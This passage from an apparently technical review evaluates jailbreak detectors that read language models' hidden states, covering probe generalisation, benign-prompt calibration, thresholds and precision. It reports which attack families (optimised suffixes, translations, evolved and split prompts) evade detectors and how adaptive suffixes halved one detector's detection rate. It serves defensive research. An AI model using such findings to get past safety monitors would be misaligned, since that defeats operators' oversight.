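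Chua and colleagues found similar structure in five model families. In hidden states during the response, they found strong harmfulness signals for persona attacks and rewritten requests, and moderate ones for the attacks hidden in code. A detector that waits for the first part of the response may therefore catch attacks that looked harmless in the prompt. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the researchers measured each attack type at the token where its signal peaked.

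### Conflicting evidence about Llama 2

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Lin and colleagues. Wagle and colleagues plotted hidden states from layers 5, 10 and 15 of Llama-2-7B on two principal components, with 150 prompts in each group. At layer 5, successful attacks lay between the harmful and harmless groups. By layer 15, according to the paper, they lay fully within the harmful region. Wagle and colleagues add that some attempts near the harmless group had failed to reach the harmful region, and connect this with the model's high refusal rate.

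The statement about failed attempts has little support. The plot has no separate group for failures, and the points in question have the colour assigned to successful attacks. The plot also shows 150 attacks labelled successful, which is hard to explain because the paper reports only 46 successes (4 in 30 attempts in one experiment and 42 in 500 in another).

The studies differ in which overlaps their main analyses measured.

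| Study | Successful attacks and benign prompts | Refused attempts and benign prompts | Refused benign and refused harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Compared by group centre | Compared by group centre, with off-topic responses included | Not measured |
| Zhao and colleagues | Measured at two tokens | Not measured, since the refused harmful prompts were direct requests | Measured at two tokens |
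| Chua and colleagues | Measured for three attack types | Not measured | Not measured |
| Wagle and colleagues | Shown in a plot | Inferred from points labelled successful | Not measured |

Only Lin and colleagues provide usable evidence about failed attempts. The choice of model cannot explain the conflicting findings on successful attacks, because the Lin, Zhao and Wagle teams all tested the chat version of Llama-2-7B.

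The choice of token for reading the hidden states could explain part of the difference between these findings. Zhao and colleagues found accepted harmful prompts in the harmful group at the end of the instruction, but in the harmless group at the end of the template. Wagle and colleagues do not state which token they used, and Lin and colleagues' phrase, "the last input text token", could mean either. The token alone would not explain why successful attacks moved towards the harmful group between layers 5 and 15, because Zhao and colleagues found the same grouping in every layer at the end of the instruction.

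The choice of layer is a more promising explanation. Lin and colleagues used the final layer, while Wagle and colleagues stopped at layer 15 of 32. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues saw prompts group by refusal only in later layers. A successful attack could therefore lie among the harmful prompts at layer 15 and move towards the harmless ones after that. Plotting the same prompts at every layer and at both tokens would test this.

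The choice of anchors and axes may also matter. Lin and colleagues matched their anchors for format and length, and chose the axes using only the anchors. Wagle and colleagues appear to have computed the axes from all four groups, including the attacks, so unusual formatting in the attacks could have shaped the plot.

Finally, some of the "successful" attacks may have been refusals. Wagle and colleagues seem to have counted an attack as successful if a short response contained no refusal language. One response they counted as a success began "As an engineering consultant, I must point" and broke off after ten tokens. They say that longer responses continued with technical content, but other prompts could have passed the same check even though the model went on to refuse them. Such prompts would naturally lie with the harmful requests.

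Both results may be correct for the layers they cover. The plot is not enough evidence to conclude that successful attacks generally lie in the harmful region or that failed attempts lie near harmless prompts.

### Predicting success from the prompt

A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's hidden states whether an attempt will succeed. Unlike plotting, this uses every dimension of the hidden states and tests the result on new prompts. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They report 10,800 attempts, although 35 times 300 is 10,500. They sent the attempts to five models and used the HarmBench classifier to label each response.

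The probes read the hidden state at the prompt's final token. For each model, the researchers balanced the data so that half the attempts were successes, which made chance accuracy 50 per cent. They trained the probes on 80 per cent of the attempts and tested them on the rest. Probes that averaged the hidden states across layers predicted success with more than 80 per cent accuracy on two Llama models and Ministral-8B, and with at least 70 per cent on Gemma-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Successful and failed attempts therefore differ in the full space, but they overlap, or at least these probes could not separate them completely.

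Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the attack method. Success rates varied widely between methods. On Ministral, the median method succeeded 26 per cent of the time and the best more than 90 per cent. Suppose a test set contained equal numbers of attempts by two methods, one with a success rate of 90 per cent and the other with 10 per cent. A probe that identified only the method would be right 90 per cent of the time without learning anything about why one attempt by a given method succeeds and another fails.

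Kirch and colleagues tested this by leaving one of the ten most successful methods out of the training data each time. Many probes did worse than chance on the methods left out. The average accuracy of each kind of probe was between 41 and 64 per cent on four of the models, and between 74 and 79 per cent on Ministral. Linear probes did about as well as more complicated ones.

Chance may be too easy a standard for the probes. The reported sizes suggest that each test contained all 300 of a method's attempts. If so, most of those attempts would have failed on several of the models. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best method succeeded only 14 per cent of the time, so always predicting failure would have been correct at least 86 per cent of the time. The probes averaged 55 to 64 per cent.

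Kirch and colleagues infer that different attack methods work through different features of the prompt, though they acknowledge that a common feature might exist that their probes could not find. Their inference agrees with the separate regions that Chua and colleagues found for their three attack types. The probe result is discouraging for builders who label refused attempts as negatives, because a detector that learns to tell failures from successes on attacks it has seen often cannot do so on new ones.

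### Wording that looks like harm

Probes that separate malicious prompts from benign ones have a related problem, in that they can perform poorly on prompts from new datasets. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the hidden state of the last token in the final layer. Accuracy exceeded 98 per cent when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, a probe trained on harmful requests from one dataset recognised only 29 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 42 per cent of those in AdvBench. A probe trained on another dataset recognised 8 and 15 per cent, respectively.

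The researchers suspected that the probes had learned the phrasing of the requests in each dataset. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, without using hidden states, was usually more than 95 per cent accurate on the same datasets. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of the malicious prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The Llama probe still classified 79 per cent of the altered AdvBench prompts as malicious. When the researchers rephrased these harmless requests, the figure fell to 4 per cent.

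Wang, Wei and colleagues attribute the false positive rate of 40 to 80 per cent on XSTest's boundary benign prompts to trigger words such as "kill". Refusal may also have contributed, since models refuse some of these prompts. If the last token was the end of the template, the results of Zhao and colleagues would predict that refused harmless prompts have hidden states similar to those of refused harmful ones.

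These tests used direct harmful requests, so they do not show how the probes would treat disguised attempts. They do weaken the other evidence from hidden states. Zhao and colleagues took most of their harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets, so some of the distance between the groups could reflect phrasing. Their experiment with "Certainly" and "No" is less open to this objection because it measured how the direction affected the model's answers. A probe can also separate refused attempts from benign prompts by style if most of a benchmark's refused prompts come from one attack program and its benign prompts come from ordinary conversations.

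Paired prompts can reduce this risk. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* uses pairs of benign and malicious prompts with almost identical wording to choose which layer its detector should read. One of its three measures divides the distance between the group averages by the spread within the groups:

$$R = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{benign}}-\mu_{\text{malicious}} \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_{\text{benign}}+\sigma_{\text{malicious}})}$$

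Here *σ* is the average distance of a group's prompts from their own centre. Middle layers gave the best separation. The comparison does not divide the malicious prompts by whether the model refused them, so it does not estimate how much refused attempts overlap with benign prompts. A builder could estimate that overlap by applying the same measure to refused attempts and benign prompts with matched wording.

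### Refusal signals earlier in the prompt

Most of these studies read the hidden state at the last token of the instruction or template. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* argues that this misses a stronger signal earlier in the prompt, which can remain when an attack suppresses the final refusal signal. Its detector, SALO, reads hidden states from many tokens and several layers.

To find the signal, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "bomb" in the harmful prompt and "cake" in the harmless one. They copied a hidden state from the harmful prompt into the model's processing of the harmless one and checked whether the model then refused. Across 40 pairs, the effect was strongest in the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word. It weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last token.

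For suffix attacks, there is a firm reason to expect the earlier signal to survive. In these models, the hidden state at token *i* depends only on tokens 1 to *i*:

$$h_i = f(x_1,\ldots,x_i)$$

A suffix that comes after the harmful request cannot change the hidden states computed for the request. The hidden states of refused and successful suffix attempts that share the same request can therefore differ only from the start of the suffix onward.

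The argument does not cover disguises that come before the request or replace its wording. In the stage-play prompt, the fictional setting comes first and can affect every token that follows. SALO's results on evolved prompts suggest that the signal is sometimes still present despite such disguises. The paper reports that, at a threshold allowing 10 per cent false positives on XSTest, SALO detects more than 85 per cent of suffix attacks and more than 97 per cent of evolved prompts, although it was not deliberately trained on either.

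SALO's detection rates do not directly show that the signal survives in successful attacks. Llama-3.1-8B resisted 88 per cent of the suffix attempts without any defence. If the researchers tested SALO on the same attempts, a detection rate of 85 per cent could in principle come entirely from failed attacks. A separate detection rate for successful attacks would show whether the signal persists when the final refusal signal has been overcome. It is easier to argue that the signal persists for evolved prompts on Mistral, where only 3 per cent of attempts failed without a defence.

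### What each pattern predicts for a detector's training

In Lin and colleagues' results for suffix attacks on Llama-2-7B, failed attempts were centred at 20, successes at 50 and harmless anchors at 100. A hypothetical detector could read only a prompt's position on this scale and put its boundary halfway between the average attack and the average benign prompt.

If the builder leaves refused attempts out of the training set, the boundary is at 75 and the detector flags everything below it. It would still flag a typical refused attempt, because refused attempts lie farther toward the harmful side than successful ones.

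If the builder includes refused attempts as attacks, the average attack moves away from the benign prompts. With nine refused attempts for every success, the average falls to 23 and the boundary falls to 61.5. The detector would still flag a typical success at 50, but it would now miss successful attacks between 61.5 and 75. Many refused attempts could therefore make the detector worse at catching successful attacks. Giving successes more weight in training would reduce this effect.

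If the builder labels refused attempts as negatives, the positives lie between two groups of negatives, and no single boundary can separate them from both. A more flexible detector could flag only the middle band, but a band that fits one attack type would not fit another. In the same model, failed rewrites were centred at 59, between successful suffix attacks at 50 and successful rewrites at 68.

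Real detectors use many more numbers, and the prediction changes with the token and layer they read.

| What the hidden states mainly represent | Refused attempts as attacks | Refused attempts as negatives | Refused attempts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, as at the end of the instruction | Labels agree with the grouping, and the detector has more examples to learn from | Similar hidden states get opposite labels | The detector will probably flag refused attempts anyway |
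| Refusal, as at the end of the template | The detector may learn to recognise refusals, flag over-refused benign prompts and miss successes | The detector has to separate successes from accepted benign prompts, perhaps by features of particular attacks | The detector faces the same difficulty with successes, and its verdict on refused attempts is hard to predict |
| Harm and refusal together, as in some middle layers | The detector may catch direct requests and refused attempts more easily than successes | The detector may learn to ignore signs of harm | The result depends on how strongly the successful attacks suppress the shared signal |

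The first row applies only if the disguise leaves the harmfulness signal intact. Persuasive rewrites sometimes suppress that signal, so both refused and successful attempts could lie among benign prompts, and labelling them as attacks could raise the false positive rate. In the second row, a detector trained without refused attempts can still learn to recognise refusals if direct harmful requests remain in the training set as attacks, because the target model refuses most of those too.

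Little evidence supports labelling refused attempts as negatives in a detector meant to handle new attacks. Hidden states that represent harm do not separate refused attempts well from successful ones, and the differences that predict success often do not generalize to unfamiliar attack methods. It is less clear whether to label refused attempts as attacks or leave them out. A builder could test this by training the same detector both ways, at the same token and layer, and comparing how often each version catches successful attacks that use a method absent from the training data.

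## Choosing the benign prompts and setting the threshold

A detector's false positive rate depends on the harmless prompts used to measure it. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold of their detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), to flag 5 per cent of the prompts in Dolly, a public collection of instructions for training chat models. It then flagged 2 per cent of a set of boundary benign prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues also set MTK to flag 5 per cent of Dolly prompts, but it flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 per cent of harmless prompts that real people had sent to chatbots, depending on the target model.

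The benign prompts also affect the detection rate, because builders usually use them to set the threshold. The threshold determines how many attack attempts the detector flags, whether or not the target model would have refused them.

### What each kind of benign prompt measures

| Kind of prompt | Examples | What the false positive rate shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated instructions | Dolly, Alpaca, UltraChat | Errors on clean, routine requests | Real users write less tidily and on more subjects |
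| Real user traffic | ToxicChat, WildChat | Errors that an operator's users would meet | Some prompts may be attacks that nobody noticed |
| Boundary benign prompts | XSTest, OR-Bench, JailbreakBench's 100 benign prompts | Errors on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Such prompts are rarer in ordinary traffic, and some labels are debatable |
| Harmless requests in attack-style wrapping | The hot chocolate recipe in BELLS | Whether the detector reacts to the disguise or to the request | The right verdict depends on what the detector is for |

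An operator who wants a single rate has to estimate how common each kind of prompt is. Suppose a detector flags 1 per cent of ordinary prompts and 30 per cent of boundary benign ones. If boundary prompts make up 2 per cent of harmless traffic, the overall rate is

$$0.98 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 30\% \approx 1.6\%$$

A benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds would report 15.5 per cent for the same detector.

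### Boundary benign prompts

Changing the benign set can reverse a result. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for signs of harmful intent in how a model's uncertainty changes as it reads a prompt. At each token, they predicted the next token from an intermediate layer's hidden state and computed the entropy of that prediction, which is high when many tokens have similar probabilities.

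Their score was the share of steps at which the entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which was down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. For example, entropies of 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2 would score 0.75 on Llama, because three of the four steps are downward. The next table gives the AUROC of this score, averaged over three sets of direct harmful requests.

| Benign prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
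|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless part of WildJailbreak | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.795 |
| UltraChat | 0.906 | 0.888 | 0.723 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the fall to overlap between JailbreakBench's benign and harmful prompts. But complete overlap would give an AUROC of 0.5. At 0.348, the benign prompt gets the higher score in about 65 per cent of random pairs of one benign and one harmful prompt. The score may therefore depend on something other than harm, such as prompt length or style. The researchers acknowledge that prompt length affects entropy and leave a comparison with simple measures of length and wording to future work.

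Some of JailbreakBench's labels are also debatable. One of its benign prompts is "Write an email that prompts a user for their login credentials." A legitimate website might send such an email, but so might the swindler in the bank example. The set has 100 benign prompts, so each disputed label can change the false positive rate by one percentage point.

Boundary benign prompts do not trouble all detectors equally. Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold for 5 per cent on Dolly and then measured false positives on OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They also retrained the competing detectors with extra OR-Bench prompts labelled benign. These are some of their results, with the share of suffix attacks that each detector caught:

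| Detector | Flagged on Dolly | Flagged on OR-Bench | Flagged on OR-Bench after retraining | Attacks caught, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend, which asks a second language model | 4% | 55% | 26% | 99%, 99% |
| HSF, a classifier on hidden states | 5% | 32% | 27% | 38%, 23% |
| SaP, which marks out a safe region of hidden states | 4% | 3% | 1% | 73%, 41% |
| MTK | 5% | 2% | – | 95% |

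The experiment does not establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that MTK owes its low false positive rate to a better representation of the prompts and not just to its data. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of reference prompts that includes 200 from OR-Bench, and the table has no version of MTK without the OR-Bench prompts. SelfDefend's false positives fell by half after retraining, with no loss of detection, so the extra data helped at least one detector.

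MTK's rate was low on OR-Bench but much higher on real traffic from ordinary users. A boundary benign set helps find a particular kind of error, but it cannot replace a sample of traffic, even if it is supposed to be a harder test.

0DIN reports that the WildGuard classifier flagged 45.0 per cent of one benign set and 5.4 per cent of another. 0DIN is a vendor whose own SusFactor competes with WildGuard, but a gap of that size is plausible given the results above.

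### Differences between subjects and target models

A detector that works well on one model may raise many false alarms on another. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, tested this with LADE, a detector that acts just before the target model starts its response. LADE reads the probabilities that the model gives to 500 possible first tokens and flags a prompt if the pattern is close to those of known harmful requests. It flagged these shares of four benign sets:

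| Target model | JailbreakBench (100 prompts) | Security (750) | Medical (1,000) | Legal (1,063) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.0% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 22.0% | 8.8% | 13.7% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.0% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 9.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0% | 10.1% | 12.8% | 6.3% |

The subject that causes the most false alarms varies by model. Security prompts cause the most on Qwen3 and none on Gemma. A single average would not show this, and it would also depend on how the builder weighted the sets. Mistral's average false alarm rate is about 10 per cent if every prompt is weighted equally and about 14 per cent if the four sets are.

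The JailbreakBench column is the least precise, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 9 percentage points for Mistral. Lee and colleagues count only the prompts that LADE flagged, leaving out any that the target model refused by itself. This is the right count for a detector's false positive rate, but a user would experience a refusal in either case.

### Harmless requests in attack-style wrapping

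If every disguised prompt in the training data is harmful, a detector can do well by learning to recognise the disguise. To guard against this, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, put both harmful and harmless requests in jailbreak templates during training. The template then does not predict the label, so their detector has to use the request inside it.

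They also built a test in which harmful and harmless prompts had matching sentence structure and length. A classifier that used only such surface features had an AUROC of 0.54 on this set, close to chance. A linear probe on the internal signals of Falcon-Mamba, one of their target models, reached 0.99. This is good evidence that the probe detected more than style, at least for requests like those in the test. In a harder test, they left the most difficult XSTest category out of the training data, and the probe's AUROC on that category was 0.78.

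These controls suit a detector of harmful requests. If wrapped harmless requests were mixed into an ordinary benign set, an exploit detector's correct detections would be counted as false positives.

### Setting a threshold from benign scores

The usual method is to choose a false positive budget *α*, run the detector on a calibration set *C* of benign prompts, and place the threshold so that a share *α* of them score above it. In symbols, the threshold is a quantile of the benign scores:

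$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

Suppose a builder has 20 curated prompts and allows a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, or one prompt. If the five highest scores are 0.31, 0.35, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.71, the builder can set the threshold at 0.44, and the detector will flag only the prompt that scored 0.71.

The operator then runs the detector on 20 harmless prompts from real users, whose five highest scores are 0.41, 0.47, 0.52, 0.60 and 0.78. Four of these exceed the threshold of 0.44, so the false positive rate is 20 per cent. To return to 5 per cent, the operator must raise the threshold to 0.60. The detector would then miss every attack of a type that scores between 0.50 and 0.58, although it caught them all at 0.44 and their scores have not changed.

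The size of the calibration set matters as well. With *n* prompts, only about *αn* lie above the threshold, and the typical error in the resulting false positive rate is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{n}}$$

For a 5 per cent budget and 200 prompts, this is about 1.6 percentage points. For a 1 per cent budget, it is 0.7 points, which is most of the budget, but it falls to about 0.3 points with 1,000 prompts.

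Lee and colleagues instead set LADE's threshold at the distance that encloses 90 per cent of the harmful reference prompts, and LADE flags anything within that distance. This roughly fixes the detection rate for requests like those in the reference set but puts no limit on false positives. It may be one reason LADE's false-positive rate on JailbreakBench varies from 1 to 28 per cent between models. An operator with a strict limit on false positives would still need to adjust the threshold using benign prompts.

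### From curated prompts to real traffic

Tehabsim and colleagues tested how well thresholds carry over from curated prompts to real traffic, with Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna as target models. They used four detectors that read internal signals: MTK, HiddenDetect, GradSafe and a linear probe they trained on the hidden states of MTK's reference prompts. GradSafe compares the changes a prompt would cause in the model's parameters with those caused by known unsafe prompts. For comparison, they added windowed perplexity, which measures only how improbable stretches of the prompt's text are.

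For each detector and model, they set the threshold to give a 5 per cent false positive rate on 200 Dolly prompts. They then ran the detector on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts.

| Detector | False positive rate on ToxicChat, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% |
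| Windowed perplexity | 12.2–17.4% |

Chance could explain a small excess, since 200 prompts give an imprecise threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that if the two sets of prompts truly matched, a detector would rarely flag more than about 9 per cent. In fact, 16 of the 20 combinations of detector and model did. With the same thresholds, 19 of the 20 combinations also flagged more than 5 per cent of WildChat prompts.

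Dolly prompts generally got lower scores than real users' prompts, which made the thresholds too low. For MTK and the linear probe, this is partly because Dolly also supplied some of their benign reference prompts, and a detector is likely to give lower scores to prompts from a familiar source. But perplexity doesn't use those reference prompts, and its threshold was still too low on every model, so real traffic must also differ from Dolly in other ways.

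The small size of the Dolly set does not explain why its threshold gave MTK a higher false positive rate, because the rate was still lower when the researchers set the threshold on equally small ToxicChat samples. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak also made little difference. Some of the remaining "benign" prompts may be attacks, particularly in WildChat, where an automatic system assigned the labels. However, even if attacks were several times as common as the 0.27 per cent that Piet and colleagues found in WildChat, they would be far too rare to explain false positive rates above 10 per cent.

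Setting the thresholds on real traffic brought false positives much closer to 5 per cent but reduced detection. On Mistral, GradSafe's average detection rate fell from 75.4 to 35.0 per cent. Its earlier threshold had also flagged 30.4 per cent of harmless ToxicChat prompts. On Vicuna, the linear probe's average detection rate fell from 76.5 to 40.3 per cent.

The comparison does not fully replicate Zhang and colleagues' work. Their main evaluation of MTK also used ToxicChat prompts, but the released code omits the procedure for setting the threshold. As the closest substitute, Tehabsim and colleagues used separate ToxicChat samples for calibration and testing. Thresholds carried over between ToxicChat and WildChat better than from Dolly to either, though not exactly. An operator would still do best to calibrate on a sample of its own traffic.

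### High AUROC with few attacks caught

With thresholds set on real traffic, Tehabsim and colleagues measured detection separately for twelve families of attack. They used attempt labelling, partly because they had found the automated judges unreliable. These are some of MTK's results at a 5 per cent budget:

| Attack family | Target model | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes on one request | Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
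| Translation into Zulu | Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Evolved prompts | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Requests split into parts | Mistral | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| Prompts from JailJudge, a benchmark for judges | Mistral | 0.918 | 55.0% |
| Evolved prompts | Llama-2 | 0.969 | 93.6% |

Two of these rows have the same AUROC, 0.918, but MTK caught only one prompt out of 500 in one row and more than half in the other. The suffix attacks on Llama-3 evidently scored above most benign prompts but just below the threshold.

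A common simplifying assumption would have given a much better forecast for the detector. If attack and benign scores both followed bell curves of equal width, the detection rate would be

$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.918 and a budget of 5 per cent give about 63 per cent. The true figure was 0.2 per cent.

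Other misses occur because the detector ranks the attacks poorly. HiddenDetect's AUROC for the same suffix attacks on Llama-3 was 0.090, so it usually gave the benign prompt the higher score. Lowering the threshold enough to catch these attacks would also flag nearly all benign prompts. When AUROC is high, a slightly lower threshold may catch many more attacks, as it did for MTK's suffix attacks on Llama-2.

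Detection falls much further at a 1 per cent budget. The next table gives each detector's average over the twelve families, shown as a range across the four target models.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 5% budget | Detection at 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.912–0.962 | 55.4–74.2% | 12.5–36.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.881–0.950 | 40.3–70.5% | 18.8–41.6% |
| GradSafe | 0.786–0.947 | 35.0–69.7% | 17.8–22.0% |
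| HiddenDetect | 0.591–0.930 | 8.5–52.9% | 0.8–26.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.521–0.595 | 12.1–25.2% | 8.5–17.1% |

At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, no internal detector caught more than 41.6 per cent of attacks on average on any model. The detectors can also rank differently at this rate than they do by AUROC. On Llama-2, perplexity had a lower AUROC than MTK (0.574 against 0.935) but caught more attacks on average (17.1 per cent against 12.5). It led because it caught every prompt in one suffix family, which added about 8 points to its average, though it missed most fluent attacks.

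The table is not a fair ranking of the detectors, because the researchers had to adapt HiddenDetect, and they also had to adapt GradSafe for every model except Llama-2. They tested only published attacks, without adjusting them to evade a detector. An attacker who knows the detector can evade it much more often. LADE's detection rate on Llama-3 fell from 100 to 48 per cent when Lee and colleagues optimised suffix attacks against it.

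### Changing the reference prompts

Some detectors depend on a second set of prompts in addition to the calibration set. Half of MTK's 1,600 reference prompts are benign and half are harmful. At each layer, MTK orders them by their distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the *k* nearest benign ones, with *k* normally 10. If *m_j* is the number of harmful reference prompts that are closer than the *j*-th nearest benign one, the average rank is

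$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

Suppose *k* is 3 and the nearest reference prompts are, in order, benign, harmful, benign, harmful, harmful and benign. The benign ones have ranks 1, 3 and 6, so their average rank is about 3.3. MTK collects this average from each layer and flags a prompt if the resulting sequence is unusual for a benign prompt.

MTK therefore detects unusual prompts, which may not be harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues found that, on three of the four models, suffix attacks had fewer harmful reference prompts ahead of their benign neighbours than benign prompts did, so the attacks looked more benign than the benign prompts by this measure.

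To check whether the choice of reference prompts caused the misses, the researchers replaced 200 of the harmful ones. In the main test, the replacements imitated the format of the suffix attacks, and in a control test, they were ordinary harmful prompts from the same source as the originals. The researchers then refitted MTK and reset its threshold for 5 per cent false positives. Each cell gives the detection rate for the suffix family, then the average for the other eleven families.

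| Replacement | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.2%, 78.5% | 43.8%, 47.2% | 1.1%, 56.3% |
| Ordinary harmful prompts | 0.0%, 55.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 0.9%, 55.9% |
| Prompts in the suffix format | 70.6%, 56.4% | 100%, 72.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% | 100%, 49.2% |

With the control, this is convincing evidence that the reference prompts affect which attacks MTK catches. On Llama-3 and Vicuna, ordinary replacements barely changed the results, while prompts in the suffix format raised detection of suffix attacks to 100 per cent and lowered the average for the other families. On Llama-2, the other families did about as badly with ordinary replacements, so their decline there cannot be attributed to the suffix format.

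The gains nearly disappear when averaged over all twelve families. The change adds about 1 point to the average on Llama-2, 3 on Llama-3 and 2 on Vicuna. On Mistral, it lowers the average from about 47 to 11 per cent and does not even help with suffix attacks. A developer who tuned the reference prompts on one model and one type of attack could easily make the detector worse on other models or attacks.

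Adding examples to LADE's reference data had a similar drawback, in the form of more false positives. When Lee and colleagues gave it a second reference set of evolved prompts that had escaped detection, its detection rate on other prompts of that type rose from 42.0 to 93.5 per cent, and its false positive rate rose from 2.2 to 5.4 per cent. Tehabsim and colleagues kept the false positive limit fixed after each change, so the drawback in their experiment was missed attacks from other families.

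Whether the target model refuses the reference prompts may matter less. Lee and colleagues chose LADE's 500 tokens using 253 direct harmful requests, 234 of which Llama-3 refused. When they chose the tokens using only the other 19, LADE still caught 96.5 per cent of harmful requests and flagged 0.13 per cent of benign ones, the same rates as with all 253. This result covers only direct requests and one step in building the detector, so results for disguised attempts could differ.

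Even a random choice of reference prompts can change the result. Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and repeatedly drew new reference prompts for MTK. On Mistral, detection of the suffix family ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. They also compared the random seeds in MTK's released settings with other seeds. Changing the seed also changes the test sample and the anomaly detector. Out of 50 runs for each model, the released seed gave the second-highest average AUROC on Llama-2 and the highest on the other three models. The researchers draw no conclusion about how the seeds were chosen, but results from a single seed are not enough to show what a typical user of MTK should expect.

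Three of the harmful reference prompts for Llama-2 were formatting errors that happened to lie close to suffix attacks. Across 50 draws, reference sets containing more of these errors tended to produce a higher AUROC for suffix attacks (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing the errors with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUROC. Some of MTK's apparent ability to recognise suffix attacks on Llama-2 therefore came from faulty data, though the errors had little to do with its low detection rate at the 5 per cent budget.

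### How many alarms are real

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, falls when attacks are rare. If attacks make up a share *π* of traffic, then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose attacks make up 1 per cent of traffic, and a detector has a 95 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false positive rate. Out of 10,000 prompts, 100 are attacks and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 benign prompts. Precision is 95 out of 194, or about 49 per cent, so slightly more than half of the alarms are false.

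No internal detector in Tehabsim and colleagues' experiments came close to that performance. The next table applies the formula to their linear probe on Llama-3, which had the highest average detection rate at a 1 per cent budget. It assumes 10,000 prompts, including 100 attacks spread evenly across the twelve families.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% budget, set on Dolly | 88 | 1,228 | 7% |
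| 5% budget, set on ToxicChat | 68 | 297 | 19% |
| 1% budget, set on ToxicChat | 42 | 40 | 51% |

The false alarm counts in the table are calculated from the false alarm rates on ToxicChat, which were 12.4, 3.0 and 0.4 per cent. Reporting only the detection rates would make the Dolly threshold look best, even though about 14 of every 15 of its alarms would be false. An inexpensive second check might handle 1,228 false alarms, but human reviewers checking the alarms would spend most of their time on harmless prompts.

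The precision of 51 per cent is uncertain because it depends on 2 false positives among 500 benign prompts. The true false positive rate could plausibly be from 0.05 to 1.4 per cent, which would put precision between about 23 and 89 per cent.

To reach 90 per cent precision with a detection rate of 95 per cent, a detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1 per cent. A builder would have to run about 3,000 benign prompts without a false positive to be reasonably confident that the rate was that low. A detector with no false positives on JailbreakBench's 100 benign prompts could still have a rate of up to about 3 per cent on similar prompts, and the result would not establish a limit for other kinds of prompts.

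## How the treatment of refused attempts changes the reported rates

Suppose a benchmark holds 1,000 attempts and 1,000 benign prompts. The target model gave harmful answers to 300 of the attempts and refused the other 700. A detector flags 285 of the successful attacks, 525 of the refused attempts and 10 of the benign prompts. If the benchmark counts refused attempts as attacks, the detection rate is 81 per cent and the false positive rate is 1 per cent. If it leaves them out, the detection rate rises to 95 per cent and the false positive rate stays at 1 per cent. If it counts them as benign, the detection rate is still 95 per cent, but the false positive rate is 31.5 per cent.

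### Two weighted averages

| What the builder does with refused attempts | Detection rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as attacks | 810/1,000 = 81.0% | 10/1,000 = 1.0% | 1,800/2,000 = 90.0% |
| Removes them | 285/300 = 95.0% | 10/1,000 = 1.0% | 1,275/1,300 = 98.1% |
| Counts them as negatives | 285/300 = 95.0% | 535/1,700 = 31.5% | 1,450/2,000 = 72.5% |

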